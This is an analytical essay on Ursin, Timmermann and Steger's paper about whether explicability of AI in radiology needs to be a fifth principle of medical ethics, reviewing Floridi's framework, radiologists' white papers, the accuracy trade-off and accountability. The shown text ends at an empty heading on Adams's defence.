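# Is Explicability a Fifth Principle of Medical Ethics? Ursin, Timmermann and Steger on AI in Radiology

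## What is explicability, and why was it proposed as a fifth principle?

*Explicability of artificial intelligence in radiology* is a medical ethics paper by Frank Ursin, Cristian Timmermann and Florian Steger, of the Institute of the History, Philosophy and Ethics of Medicine at Ulm University in Germany. The journal *Bioethics* published it online in July 2021 and in print in February 2022. Doctors and ethicists commonly reason about medical decisions with four principles, and Ursin, Timmermann and Steger ask whether AI makes it necessary to add a fifth, explicability. This is roughly the demand that people be able to understand how an AI system reaches its results. They conclude that a fifth principle is unnecessary because the four already cover what explicability would require in medicine. They base this conclusion on a reading of seven position statements by radiological associations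 and on a conceptual argument. They still see some use in the word, because it draws attention to how much more a doctor must do than disclose information.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI should be explicable. Ursin and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Anna Jobin and colleagues, in which 73 of 84 guidelines for ethical AI (87%) included some form of this demand. The guideline writers used various terms, including transparency, understandability, intelligibility, interpretability and explainability, and "explicability" is the umbrella term for them. The dispute is over whether explicability is a fifth principle or subordinate to the existing four.

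### The four principles and the black box

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out the four principles in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. Respect for autonomy means letting competent patients decide for themselves, so a radiologist who proposes a needle biopsy explains the procedure and accepts a refusal. Beneficence means doing good, as when a screening mammogram catches a tumour early enough to treat. Non-maleficence means avoiding harm, which in radiology includes using the lowest radiation dose that gives a usable image. Justice means treating patients fairly and sharing resources fairly, for instance by giving the next free MRI slot to the patient who needs it most urgently.

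None of the four principles outranks the others in advance. A CT scan of a child's head may reveal a bleed, but it also exposes the child to radiation. The doctor has to work out what each principle requires in this case and then weigh those requirements against each other. Ethicists call this reasoning principlism, and according to Ursin and colleagues, it has grown since the 1970s into the dominant approach in medical ethics.

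Respect for autonomy requires informed consent. Ursin and colleagues break consent into five parts: someone discloses the relevant information, the patient has the capacity to understand it, the choice is voluntary, the patient is competent to make it, and the patient actually decides. AI makes the first two harder to achieve, because doctors cannot easily explain what they do not understand.

The difficulty comes from how the software works. Most AI in radiology is machine learning, most commonly deep learning. A deep-learning image reader takes in a scan as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and runs them through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, combines them and passes the results to the next, until the last layer outputs something like "87% likely to be malignant". An algorithm sets the weights, rather than a person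 choosing them by hand. Usually, developers run the network on a large set of scans already labelled with the right answer, and the algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch of errors until the outputs mostly match the labels. Then they test the network on new scans.

The result is a black-box system, meaning one whose users cannot follow the route from input to output. Its developers can print out every weight and retrace every multiplication, but they cannot read the reasons for an output from those calculations. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, illustrates this with AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Its makers published a precise account of how it selects a move, but that account leaves out which features of a given move counted in its favour. Older rule-based software does not have this problem, since the programmer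 wrote the reasons into the code.

A neural network used in radiology might learn to associate cancer with a faint mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. A radiologist could not tell from the percentage on the screen whether the network had detected this mark or a tumour.

### Floridi's proposal

The idea of a fifth principle began outside medicine. The philosopher Luciano Floridi chaired the scientific committee of AI4People, a European initiative on the social impact of AI, which wanted an ethical footing for its policy recommendations. By then so many organisations had issued principles for AI that one more list would have added to the clutter. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, therefore condensed six existing documents:

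- the Asilomar AI Principles, from a 2017 conference of the Future of Life Institute
- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI
- the general principles in the engineering body IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*
- a statement by the European Commission's advisory group on ethics
- five principles from a committee of the UK House of Lords
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies

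Floridi and Cowls presented the analysis again in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019). They feared a "market for principles" in which companies and governments would pick the ones they liked best.

Both papers count 47 principles in the six documents. (Ursin and colleagues give 49 for the 2019 paper, which looks like a mistake.) Floridi and Cowls left out of this total five of the 23 Asilomar principles, which they treated as matters of research practice, and five of the Partnership's eight tenets. They found that most of the remaining principles fitted the four principles of bioethics. This did not surprise them, because they regard bioethics as the branch of applied ethics closest to digital ethics.

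The four principles did not cover everything in the documents, which also called for "transparency", "accountability", "intelligibility", or systems that are "understandable and interpretable". Floridi and Cowls saw all these as responses to something seemingly new about AI, which is that only experts, and sometimes not even they, can see or understand how it works. They named the missing principle explicability and divided it into intelligibility ("how does it work?") and accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). The 2019 paper adds that AI has to be intelligible to lay people, such as patients, as well as to engineers.

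They use an analogy to argue for a new principle rather than a new application of the old ones. They ask whether, with AI, "we" are the patient receiving the treatment or the doctor prescribing it. Their answer is that it depends on who "we" are, because a small fraction of humanity is building systems that change the lives of almost everyone else. They seem to mean that the bioethical principles take the roles of doctor and patient as given, while AI leaves them unsettled, so people first need to find out what the technology does and who is accountable for it.

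They then say what explicability does for each of the other four principles. They treat beneficence and non-maleficence together, arguing that for AI to do good and avoid harm, people must be able to understand what good or harm it is doing, and in which ways. A hospital with a new program for spotting lung nodules, for example, would need to know whether it leads to earlier diagnoses or needless biopsies. This part of the case is weaker than it looks, because the hospital could find out by following its patients, even if no one understood how the network analyses a scan.

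On autonomy, they hold that people making a "decision about who should decide" must know how the AI would act in their place. They have in mind a pilot who hands the aircraft to the autopilot and can take it back. A radiologist who lets software sort the morning's scans by urgency makes this kind of decision. This differs somewhat from autonomy in the clinic, where the patient makes a choice about treatment.

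The second half of explicability relates to justice. If an AI system contributes to a serious bad outcome, such as a missed fracture, someone has to establish whether the radiologist, the hospital or the manufacturer should be held responsible. Floridi and Cowls argue that this requires an adequate understanding of why the outcome arose. They describe explicability's overall role as "enabling the other principles", a phrase that leaves open whether explicability is a principle in its own right.

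Floridi and Cowls excluded documents written for a single sector, so none of the six they used was a medical guideline. They borrowed four principles from medicine, found them insufficient for AI in society at large, and added a fifth. They did not argue that medical ethics itself was missing a principle.

### The way back into medicine

On 18 December 2018, about three weeks after the AI4People paper appeared, the European Commission's 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which included all five principles and credited AI4People. Under explicability, the group asked for systems that people with different levels of expertise can understand and audit, and for openness about the intentions of those who build and deploy them. It also called explicability a precondition for informed consent, which linked the new principle to a long-standing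 concern of medical ethics.

The group received more than 500 comments on the draft and presented the final version, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, on 8 April 2019. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* lists only four principles in that version: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Beneficence was no longer a separate principle. Floridi and Cowls write that the guidelines "largely" adopted their framework and in turn influenced the OECD's recommendation on AI, which reached 42 countries. Floridi was a member of the expert group, so the guidelines are better evidence of the idea's influence than independent support for it.

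In 2019, Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues proposed a five-principle framework for radiology, their own specialty, and Akinci D'Antonoli returned to it in an overview the following year. They added explicability to Beauchamp and Childress's four principles, drawing on AI4People, the European guidelines and the Asilomar and Montreal documents. Ursin and colleagues examine this proposal to add a principle designed for AI in general to the ethics of a medical specialty.

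Ursin, Timmermann and Steger report finding five frameworks that build on the four principles and add explicability: the two papers by Floridi and his co-authors, two European Commission documents, and Akinci D'Antonoli's proposal. That is closer to one idea spreading than to five groups reaching the same conclusion independently.

### Early doubts and a narrower definition

Robbins objects to making explicability a principle for AI. He agrees that some decisions need explaining, but thinks the need depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on who or what made it. He asks his daughter for a reason when she hits her brother but doesn't need one when she suddenly starts dancing, and no one would conclude from this that children as such ought to be explicable. Similarly, a computer's moves in a board game don't need explaining, but a refused loan does, whether a person or a machine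 refused it.

Robbins also argues, in what his title calls a "catch", that people can judge whether an explanation is acceptable only if they already know which considerations ought to count. If they know that, he says, they can program those considerations directly and do not need machine learning. This argument seems weaker in radiology than he suggests, because a doctor can recognise a bad reason, such as the scanner mark, without being able to write down all the good ones.

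His view does not exempt radiology from explanation, because he lists medical diagnosis among the decisions that require one. He would keep opaque machine learning from making any such decision. He is less strict about software that only assists, such as a program that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for the human operators.

The other doubt, which concerns medicine directly, is that accurate results matter more in medical decisions than the ability to explain them. Ursin and colleagues cite Alex John London's 2019 article in the *Hastings Center Report* for this position. They see a technical trade-off behind it, in which more explicable systems are less accurate. Where the trade-off holds, a hospital that insists on explanations may miss more tumours.

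Ursin and colleagues, writing after both of these critics, first define the term more narrowly. They use "transparency" to mean, usually, not withholding information. This is mostly a negative duty, so the hospital must not conceal that software helped to read the scan, or what it knows about the software's errors. Explainability is a positive duty to provide the information and make a substantial effort so that patients understand how it came about and what it implies. They reserve "explicability" for this second, more demanding task. The distinction suits black-box systems, because transparency does little to help when anyone can inspect a network's weights but nobody can interpret them.

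It also makes their concept of explicability narrower than Floridi's. The working definition leaves out the question "who is responsible for the way it works?", which was half of the original principle, though responsibility comes up often in the rest of their paper.

Physicians, patients and developers all have a stake in the explanation, but they do not need the same one. Physicians want one because, as experts, they must avoid harm and inform their patients. Patients may want one to decide about treatment, or simply to understand their condition and how it was assessed. Developers become involved when physicians require them to explain how a system arrived at a diagnosis. A developer might, for instance, supply a heat map showing which parts of a brain scan contributed most to a finding of a tumour. Robbins, who gives this example, expects the map to be useless to the patient but accepts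 this, because he thinks the explanation is meant to help the physician accept or overrule the result. Under Ursin and colleagues' definition, the radiologist still has the harder task of turning the map into something the patient can follow.

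## What reasons did radiologists' associations give for explicability?

Ursin and colleagues read what radiologists' associations had written about AI to see how the general demand for explicability had reached medical practice. They chose radiology because it was further along with AI than most specialties. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 80 AI algorithms for radiology, and nearly three quarters of medical deep learning research dealt with diagnostic imaging. In a survey they cite, 56% of radiologists used AI for at least one task, such as moving urgent scans to the top of the list or sharpening images.

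On 8 October 2020, Ursin, Timmermann and Steger searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for texts on artificial intelligence and radiology that also contained "white paper" or "statement". They found 97 records and kept seven, published between 2018 and 2020, after removing duplicates and ineligible texts. They examined whether each text referred to explicability or something like it, what reasons its writers gave, and which ethical principles the writers cited.

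### The seven white papers

One working group of the Canadian Association of Radiologists wrote two of the seven documents. The others came from the French radiology community, the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists, the European Society of Radiology, a group of seven European and North American societies, and two international bodies of radiographers, the staff who operate the scanners. Ursin and colleagues found the opacity of AI systems given as a reason in all seven documents, so the table lists only the other reasons.

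| White paper | Term used | Reasons besides opacity | Framework cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2018 | understandability (implied) | radiologists must know the software's value, weaknesses and possible errors | none |
| Canada, 2019 | transparency | fear of suspicion and public backlash; disclosure of financial interests | none |
| France, 2018 | transparency, comprehensibility, intelligibility, demonstrability | finding out why a system failed; explanations open to audit; quality and safety; justifying judgements | the 23 Asilomar principles |
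| Australia and New Zealand, 2019 | transparency, explainability, interpretability | radiologists must be able to interpret the basis of a result and explain how it can affect care | none |
| European Society of Radiology, 2019 | understandability (implied) | radiologists must understand how and why decisions were made | Asimov's three laws of robotics |
| Seven European and North American societies, 2019 | transparency, interpretability, explainability | trust of patients and providers; consent to automated decisions under EU data protection law | none |
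| Radiographers, 2020 | understandability (implied) | avoiding errors; making decisions | none |

The shared worry about opacity covers several different problems. Goisauf and Cano Abadía's (2022) review of 56 papers, *Ethics of AI in Radiology*, relays a distinction between three: people may keep quiet about how they use patients' data, nobody may be able to follow how a system works, or a system may find a pattern that medical knowledge cannot explain. The Canadian call to disclose financial interests addresses secrecy but does not help a radiologist understand how a program reads a scan.

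The associations also differ in what they want done. The Canadian group recommended in 2018 that radiologists get training in AI. The Society of Radiographers' *Artificial intelligence and the radiographer* reports a similar conclusion from the radiographers, who wrote that safe use depends on educating the workforce. Training is worthwhile but cannot make a black-box system readable. According to the summary in the European Society of Radiology's *Developing a code of ethics on AI in radiology*, the seven European and North American societies ask that AI be "appropriately transparent", which leaves plenty of room for disagreement about what is appropriate.

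Only two of the white papers are listed with an ethical framework, and one of those frameworks is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Under these laws, a robot may not harm humans, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Neri, de Souza and colleagues (2019) apply the laws to imaging software in the European society's white paper, *What the radiologist should know about artificial intelligence*. They say that the software should reach the best possible diagnosis, that radiologists should supervise its training, and that everyone should expect it to become obsolete. But they also call the laws fictional and note that no regulator can ensure that a product obeys them. They want AI to meet the same standards of evidence as a new drug or device.

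Ursin and colleagues may have missed a third framework. They write that the 2019 Canadian paper discusses transparent design in the context of James Moor's "just consequentialism", which balances good consequences against justice, but they list no framework for that paper in their table.

None of the seven cites a five-principle framework, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because some of the white papers came out too early. The French one appeared online on 22 November 2018, just before the AI4People paper, and Neri and colleagues published theirs four days before the final EU guidelines.

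### The French rule

The French radiologists went furthest, in *Artificial intelligence and medical imaging 2018* (2018). They adapted the Asilomar principles to radiology and added ten of their own. Under one Asilomar principle, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. Under another, an autonomous system involved in "judicial decision-making" should give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. The French radiologists changed this phrase to "judicial/medical decision-making", so the principle also covers medicine.

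They then argue that a diagnosis needs a justification. They conclude that nobody should use an algorithm, even as a second opinion, if a physician cannot explain its result to the patient.

The French rule is surprisingly strict about second opinions. It would bar opaque tools even from serving as a second reader, which checks a scan alongside the radiologist. Neri and colleagues report that the literature on older detection software mostly recommends it for this cautious role, and never as an independent reader.

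One argument for being so strict is the worry, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen (2025) in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, that a doctor has no rational way to settle a disagreement with a black box. For example, a radiologist who sees a harmless cyst where the software reports a probable cancer does not know what to look at again. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor who weighs the output alongside other evidence can still explain the diagnosis to the patient. That seems right when the other evidence is strong, but it is less convincing when the diagnosis would have been different without the software's output.

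How many tools the rule would ban depends on what counts as an explanation. Many image-reading tools would pass if a heat map were enough, but hardly any deep-learning tool would if the doctor had to retrace how it reached its result. The French group suggests basing systems on "possibilities instead of probabilities" so that results remain demonstrable to some degree, but Ursin and colleagues do not describe what such a system would look like.

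Ursin, Timmermann and Steger note that the French paper leaves radiologists responsible for every decision, even an automated one, and they take this to play down the importance of explicability. But that responsibility could equally make explicability more important, since someone who has to answer for a result has more reason to want to understand it.

### Why the idea appeared, and what justifies it

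Ursin and colleagues distinguish between why explicability emerged in radiology and what justifies it. A hospital might introduce a hand-washing rule because inspectors insist on one, but the rule is justified because fewer patients catch infections.

In their conclusion, Ursin and colleagues say that radiologists adopted explicability from higher-level policies, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and in response to new technical problems brought by machine learning. The associations justify it as a way to prevent harm from software errors, help doctors understand and communicate results, make decisions transparently, and obtain informed consent. Only these justifications bear on whether medicine needs a fifth principle, and Ursin and colleagues argue that the existing four cover them.

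Ursin, Timmermann and Steger first call the technology's peculiarities a justification for explicability, but in their conclusion they call them an explanation. The conclusion makes more sense. Doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully knowing how it works, so opacity alone does not show that anyone needs to know how something works. It has to lead to something else that matters, such as errors nobody notices.

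The evidence that the idea came from policy is weak. In Ursin, Timmermann and Steger's table, only the European and North American societies cite the GDPR. They also write that the FDA "requires explicability", but they cite a discussion paper about a proposed framework.

The GDPR is narrower than they suggest. The relevant passage, quoted in *The Right to Explanation in AI* (Noë, Bouhouita-Guermech and Zawati, 2025), concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing". A radiologist who uses software but reads the scan and signs the report has not left the decision solely to a machine. Ursin and colleagues nevertheless infer from the GDPR that clinics must not use opaque systems without "a certain degree of explicability", and leave the degree to further research.

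### Weaknesses in the method

The seven documents are a small sample, and they are not fully independent. The Canadian association issued two of them, the European Society of Radiology issued one, and both joined the European and North American statement. Jacob Jaremko and An Tang worked on both Canadian papers and the joint statement, and Adrian Brady worked on the European society's paper and the joint statement. The radiographers belong to a different profession, and Ursin and colleagues included them to add another perspective.

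A search of one database for "white paper" or "statement" can also miss associations that called their document a guideline or published it only on their website. No national society from Asia, Africa or Latin America appears. Goisauf and Cano Abadía searched five databases with twelve search strings, but they were looking for academic papers in general, so the two searches are not directly comparable.

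A bigger problem is how much Ursin and colleagues had to infer. They found explicability only implied in three of the seven papers, and none of the seven names the four principles as such. Their summary of the European society's paper shows the risk. They say its reason is that the radiologist must understand how and why decisions were made. But Neri and colleagues write in that paper of a "basic human need" to understand important decisions, and illustrate it with a patient whose doctor says that the computer recommends surgery. They raise as an open question whether radiologists remain responsible for results they cannot understand, but do not say that radiologists must understand them.

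Ursin and colleagues also make a slip in the introduction, where they write that the 73 guidelines from Jobin and colleagues' review dealt with "communicating to patients how results were achieved". The guidelines were for AI in general, and later in the paper they are correctly described as calling for explicability or similar concepts. That category was broad. Transparency was its most common term, and it also included disclosure. Much of it is only transparency as Ursin and colleagues define it, so the count is weak evidence of support for their more demanding notion of explicability.

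The finding that radiologists' associations worried about black boxes still holds. Goisauf and Cano Abadía found the same worry throughout the academic literature, along with concern about bias. But seven overlapping documents are not enough to show which reasons radiologists in general find most important.

### Does explicability cost accuracy?

Ursin and colleagues present the trade-off between accuracy and explicability as a dilemma. They think the associations lean towards explicability because the associations see AI as an assistant to a radiologist who remains responsible.

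The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that the dilemma is general. In the account Blackman and Veerapen quote, she holds that deep-learning models do not necessarily predict better than interpretable ones. Many of the seemingly best models score well because of overfitting, meaning that they have learned quirks of the test data that do not recur elsewhere. An interpretable model may therefore perform better in a new hospital.

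Blackman and Veerapen answer with an argument from mathematical optimisation. Let A be the set of all algorithms that can do a given task, E the explainable ones among them, and p(a) the performance of an algorithm a. Because E is a part of A, it follows that

max p(a) for a in E ≤ max p(a) for a in A.

The best explainable algorithm can perform as well as the best algorithm overall, but never better. They conclude that requiring explainability either reduces performance or leaves it unchanged.

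This is true but proves little, because the loss of accuracy may be zero and the same inequality holds for any restriction, including a rule that the software must run on the hospital's own computers. It also concerns the best algorithms that could exist, whereas hospitals have to choose among those that developers have found. Suppose the best opaque product on sale is right 91% of the time and the best explainable one 93%. The inequality still holds, and the hospital should buy the explainable one. Blackman and Veerapen accept that some explainable models can outperform some opaque ones. They regard this as a point about individual products, but those are what matter to a radiology department with a budget.

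A second difficulty is what "performance" means. If it means only the software's accuracy, it leaves out the doctor. Critics quoted in the same review point out that accuracy is far from enough to improve health, because people respond to a program's output differently than to their own judgement.

Some developers try to avoid choosing between explanation and performance. Gallée, Kniesel and Ropinski (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, describe "gray box" systems, whose designers build in the explanation from the start. One type compares a new scan with examples it has learned and shows the doctor the most similar images from its training data. Gallée and colleagues report that such designs aim to explain results without notable loss of performance, but exist for only a few applications so far.

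Heat maps avoid the trade-off in another way. Software computes them from a trained network without changing it, so the network stays as accurate as before, but the explanation may be wrong. The trade-off between accuracy and explicability should therefore be tested for each tool, and Ursin and colleagues were too quick to treat it as a fixed property of AI.

### Do explanations help doctors catch errors?

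In their white papers, the associations argue for explicability in large part as a way to prevent harm. This argument assumes that people who see an explanation will notice when the software is wrong.

There is good evidence that this can work for developers. Gallée and colleagues describe a system for judging pneumonia risk from chest X-rays that did much worse outside the hospital where researchers had developed it. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machines used in intensive care, where the sickest patients were. In another case, heat maps for a COVID-19 detector highlighted areas outside the lungs, and even outside the body, from which a developer could tell that something had gone wrong.

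A map that highlights the right area is harder to interpret, because the network may still be relying on an irrelevant feature of the lung. Gallée and colleagues warn that such maps can lead people to overestimate a model.

The evidence is less encouraging for doctors at work. Blackman and Veerapen cite findings that clinicians "struggle to consistently distinguish between accurate and inaccurate AI predictions" and that wrong predictions can mislead them. They use these findings to challenge the assumption that clinicians will correct errors when given an explanation, but they do not say whether the clinicians were reading scans.

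Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, is more sceptical still about explanations that a second program produces after the fact. He compares them to a translation from a language nobody can read. If people could check the translation against the original, they would not need it. He cites an experiment in which people with advanced training in mathematics and machine learning classified cases. One group also saw scores showing how much each input had contributed to the software's output. The scores confused them, and they did no better than the other group. The participants were not radiologists, so the result applies only loosely to radiology.

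Robbins grants that explanations can be useful for research, for example by pointing to an unknown sign of skin cancer that scientists could then test. But he sees no ethical value in them, partly because people can check many outputs directly. If software classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it was right. This works for evaluating software across many patients, but it helps the individual patient less, because a correct reading might have made the biopsy unnecessary.

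The alternative is to study how a tool performs in use. Blackman and Veerapen cite a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that had surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting. Staff did not need an explanation of any single output to discover this. Ursin and colleagues discuss two checklists for clinical trials of AI that take a similar approach, SPIRIT-AI for planning a trial and CONSORT-AI for reporting one. Both emphasise analysing the system's errors.

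### Statements and law in 2026

At least one leading society has moved in the same direction. In January 2026, when 69% of UK radiology departments were already using AI, the Royal College of Radiologists published *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare*. The College wants vendors to disclose what data they trained a model on, regulators to demand stronger evidence for riskier uses, a national system for reporting errors, and a national debate about who is liable when AI contributes to a mistake. It doesn't ask for explanations of individual results in any of its five recommendations. EU law includes a right to explanation, but it probably doesn't help most radiology patients. Article 86 of the AI Act, as Noë and colleagues quoted it in 2025, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in certain decisions that significantly affect them. It applies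 only to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and diagnostic software normally counts as high-risk under separate provisions, as a medical device.

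## Do the four principles already cover explicability?

Ursin and colleagues make their case against a fifth principle in about two pages at the end of their paper. They do not number the steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Adding a principle has costs. The set may lose its claim to be universal, each principle may count for less, and it becomes harder to follow how they interact.
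2. A candidate therefore need not become a principle if the existing ones already cover what it demands.
3. Explicability helps to prevent harm, which non-maleficence and beneficence already require.
4. It makes informed consent possible and lets patients understand their own condition, which respect for autonomy already requires.
5. It gives patients an equal chance to clear up their doubts, and a justification when someone denies them care they could reasonably expect. Justice already requires both.
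6. Explicability demands nothing else.
7. So the four principles suffice.

Ursin, Timmermann and Steger never state step 6, but their conclusion depends on it, because a single demand that the four principles miss would reopen the question of whether a fifth is needed. They also become less cautious as the argument proceeds, first writing that explicability "may not have to be recognized" as a principle if the others cover it, and then concluding that there is no need for it.

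Step 3 applies to both doctors and manufacturers. A patient whose doctor has to explain a finding can count on some human oversight of the software. The doctor can cite the duty to avoid harm when asking a manufacturer for an understandable system. Step 5 concerns cases such as a program that puts a patient at the back of the queue for an MRI scan. If the hospital answers other patients' questions but not hers, she can complain of discrimination. She may also claim a right to know why she has to wait, in case the ranking is based on an error.

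### Instrumental and intrinsic value

Something has instrumental value if it is a means to something else, and intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake. An explanation that leads a radiologist to notice a software error has instrumental value, and Ursin and colleagues think most of explicability's value is instrumental. But they also think it has some intrinsic value. Patients may care that doctors followed the right procedure, whatever the outcome, and may want to understand their illness even if nobody can treat it.

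Ursin and colleagues argue that autonomy and justice already protect this value, so it does not need a fifth principle, even though something that matters for its own sake seems to deserve separate recognition. Autonomy requires that people know their situation and why others have assessed it that way. Justice requires doctors to treat patients as equals in a conversation, which a doctor fails to do by refusing to explain something important.

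Respect for autonomy covers some patients' requests for an explanation more easily than others. Suppose a man with an inoperable tumour asks how the software found it. He may have no medical decision left that depends on the answer, although he might use it to decide whether to seek a second opinion. If he simply wants to know, respect for autonomy covers his request only if it protects understanding as well as choice. Ursin and colleagues assume that it protects both, but they don't argue for this.

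Ursin, Timmermann and Steger distinguish inconsistently between intrinsic and instrumental value. In the discussion they say that explicability has intrinsic value "as an element facilitating informed consent", although facilitating consent is an instrumental role. In the conclusion they list the same contribution as instrumental. The inconsistency matters little, because the principle of autonomy covers consent either way.

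Ursin and colleagues also mention radiologists' scientific curiosity as a reason to value explicability in itself, but they treat it as an interest in knowledge rather than a matter of medical ethics. None of the four principles requires a hospital to satisfy this curiosity, and it would be odd to add an ethical principle to cover it.

Ursin and colleagues want to keep the word "explicability", even if the four principles already cover everything it requires, because it reminds doctors that getting patients to understand something is more demanding than telling them. To explain a finding, a doctor has to work out how it came about and then put this in terms that suit what the patient already knows. Doctors who keep the word in mind can check whether they are meeting the four principles when they inform patients.

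### Do the costs and the coverage test hold up?

The first drawback is a loss of universality. Beauchamp and Childress justify their principles by appeal to common morality, meaning norms that they take to hold for everyone. A principle about machine learning could hardly have that standing, because machine learning did not exist for most of history. A defender could reply that the underlying norm is older and wider, for instance that people who make serious decisions about others should be able to account for those decisions.

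Medical codes have also gone beyond the four principles without obvious harm. The World Medical Association's revised international code of 2022 recognises respect for human life and human dignity as well. *Toward a Global Bioethics* argues that such a code may be another specification of common morality, as legitimate as Beauchamp and Childress's own, but leaves open whether the two extra principles stand alone or specify the other four.

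The worry about interactions can be made more precise by counting the pairs of principles that can conflict. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n principles, so four principles give 6 pairs and five give 10. Ursin and colleagues mention frameworks with seven principles for public health, ten for global health nursing and 16 for AI in nuclear medicine, which gives 120 pairs. These examples show the danger of long lists, but going from 6 pairs to 10 is a modest increase that a useful principle could justify. Step 1 therefore only puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to add a principle.

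The coverage test in step 2 implies that one of the four principles, non-maleficence, did not need to be separate. The Belmont Report, an American document on research ethics from the late 1970s, listed only three principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) and placed the duty to avoid harm under beneficence. Beauchamp and Childress separated non-maleficence from beneficence because a duty not to injure people differs from a duty to help them, and is often stricter. This suggests that a better test is whether treating a norm separately would change how people reason. Ursin and colleagues do not apply this test to explicability.

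Step 5 raises the suspicion that the four principles can be stretched to cover anything. Equal treatment alone does not secure an explanation, because a hospital that explains nothing to anyone treats its patients equally. The step therefore depends on the right to justification, which Ursin and colleagues take from the political philosopher Rainer Forst rather than from Beauchamp and Childress. They take their idea of patients as peers of equal standing from another political philosopher, Nancy Fraser. Both ideas are plausible parts of justice, but they go well beyond sharing scanners and treatments fairly. If critics of a fifth principle may enlarge the old ones whenever something does not fit, hardly any proposal for a new principle could succeed.

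The radiologists' statements cannot establish step 6 either. Even if the four principles cover the reasons in these seven documents, another document could give a reason they don't cover. Ursin and colleagues say only that the principles cover "almost all" the reasons they found. They do add arguments about autonomy and justice that the associations did not make. Nobody can list every possible reason in advance, so it seems right to ask defenders of a fifth principle to name something that the four leave out.

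### Accountability

Accountability is the most obvious part of explicability that the four principles might not cover. Floridi and colleagues included it, but Ursin and colleagues' working definition leaves it out, so showing that the four principles cover explicability under that definition does not show that they cover accountability.

Either half of explicability can exist without the other. A radiologist might be able to explain how a program missed a fracture, but the patient would have nobody to hold responsible if the hospital and the manufacturer each insisted that the other should pay. A law could also make the manufacturer pay for every error, so that a patient would be compensated even if nobody could explain what went wrong.

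Loi, Heitz and Christen (2020), in *A comparative assessment and synthesis of twenty ethics codes on AI*, keep these matters separate. They found that the codes set out three types of procedure: controlling and documenting a system, informing people about it, and assigning responsibility for it. They turned these into principles of control, transparency and accountability. Adding them to the four from medicine makes seven, so on this view a single fifth principle is too few.

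But Loi and colleagues call their three additions procedural and say that these support the values in the other four principles. This is close to the enabling role that Floridi and colleagues gave explicability, and it leaves the same question open. A procedure can be indispensable without being a basic principle of medical ethics. Hospitals, for example, need patient records to treat people safely, but nobody proposes record-keeping as a principle.

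In *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, Adams (2023) reads Ursin and colleagues as covering accountability through justice, since patients must be able to understand and appeal against decisions about their care. This covers the patient's side but doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among a radiologist, a hospital, a software company and the supplier of the training data. The Swiss Alliance for Data-Intensive Services' *Code of Ethics for Data-Based Value Creation* (2020), which Loi, Heitz and Christen helped to edit, holds that one firm can achieve accountability only if the whole network of firms does, so each must give the others the information they need.

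Someone who accepts only four principles could still derive these duties. Justice gives an injured patient a claim against whoever was responsible, and non-maleficence gives companies a reason to keep the records that show who it was. This looks like a workable extension of Ursin and colleagues' argument, but they do not make it, so their claim that the four principles suffice is less well supported for accountability than for intelligibility.

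### A requirement, a rule or a principle?

João Cortese and colleagues also reject a fifth principle, but they argue from the concept of a principle rather than from medical documents. As Adams describes their view, a moral principle is a general norm concerned with final ends, such as not harming people. Explicability is instead either an "epistemic requirement", something people need to know in order to follow the principles, or an ethical demand derived from them. They argue that if explicability matters only alongside other principles, it depends on them and is not itself a principle.

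This explains why coverage by the existing four principles should count against a proposed fifth, which Ursin and colleagues leave unexplained. There is always a further reason to give a patient an explanation, such as enabling her to decide, whereas the duty not to harm her does not rest on another medical principle in the same way.

Beauchamp and Childress treat truthfulness, fidelity, privacy and confidentiality as derivative norms that are still binding unless something more important outweighs them. A radiologist who lies about a scan does wrong even though truthfulness is not one of the four principles. Explicability would fit well among these norms, and the comparison would have helped Ursin and colleagues answer the worry that rejecting a fifth principle downgrades explicability. Part of the dispute may be verbal, since Beauchamp and Childress are willing to call these norms derivative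 principles as well as rules.

The comparison also affects Cheon's (2025) more recent proposal, in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, that explicability is a prima facie duty, one that holds unless there are good reasons to override it. The duty would apply wherever machine learning is used in morally significant situations. Cheon thinks its two purposes are to let the people who use an algorithm make their own informed decisions and to ensure that those affected have good grounds for trusting the result.

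The four principles seem to cover the second purpose, though not obviously. Cheon distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, since patients can trust a bad system or distrust a good one. To deserve trust, a system must be competent, and the people and institutions behind it must respond to the interests of those who rely on them. Cheon ties fairness to competence, because people expect an algorithm's decisions to be fair and unbiased. Justice already requires fair and unbiased decisions, and non-maleficence requires a diagnostic tool to be accurate enough not to hurt patients. Responding to patients' interests and values seems to fall under beneficence and respect for autonomy.

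Cheon also describes explicability as a means to "more fundamental values like autonomy and trustworthiness". Ursin and colleagues have little reason to object to a prima facie duty of this kind, because truthfulness is also a prima facie duty and did not need to become a fifth principle.

### Adams's defence

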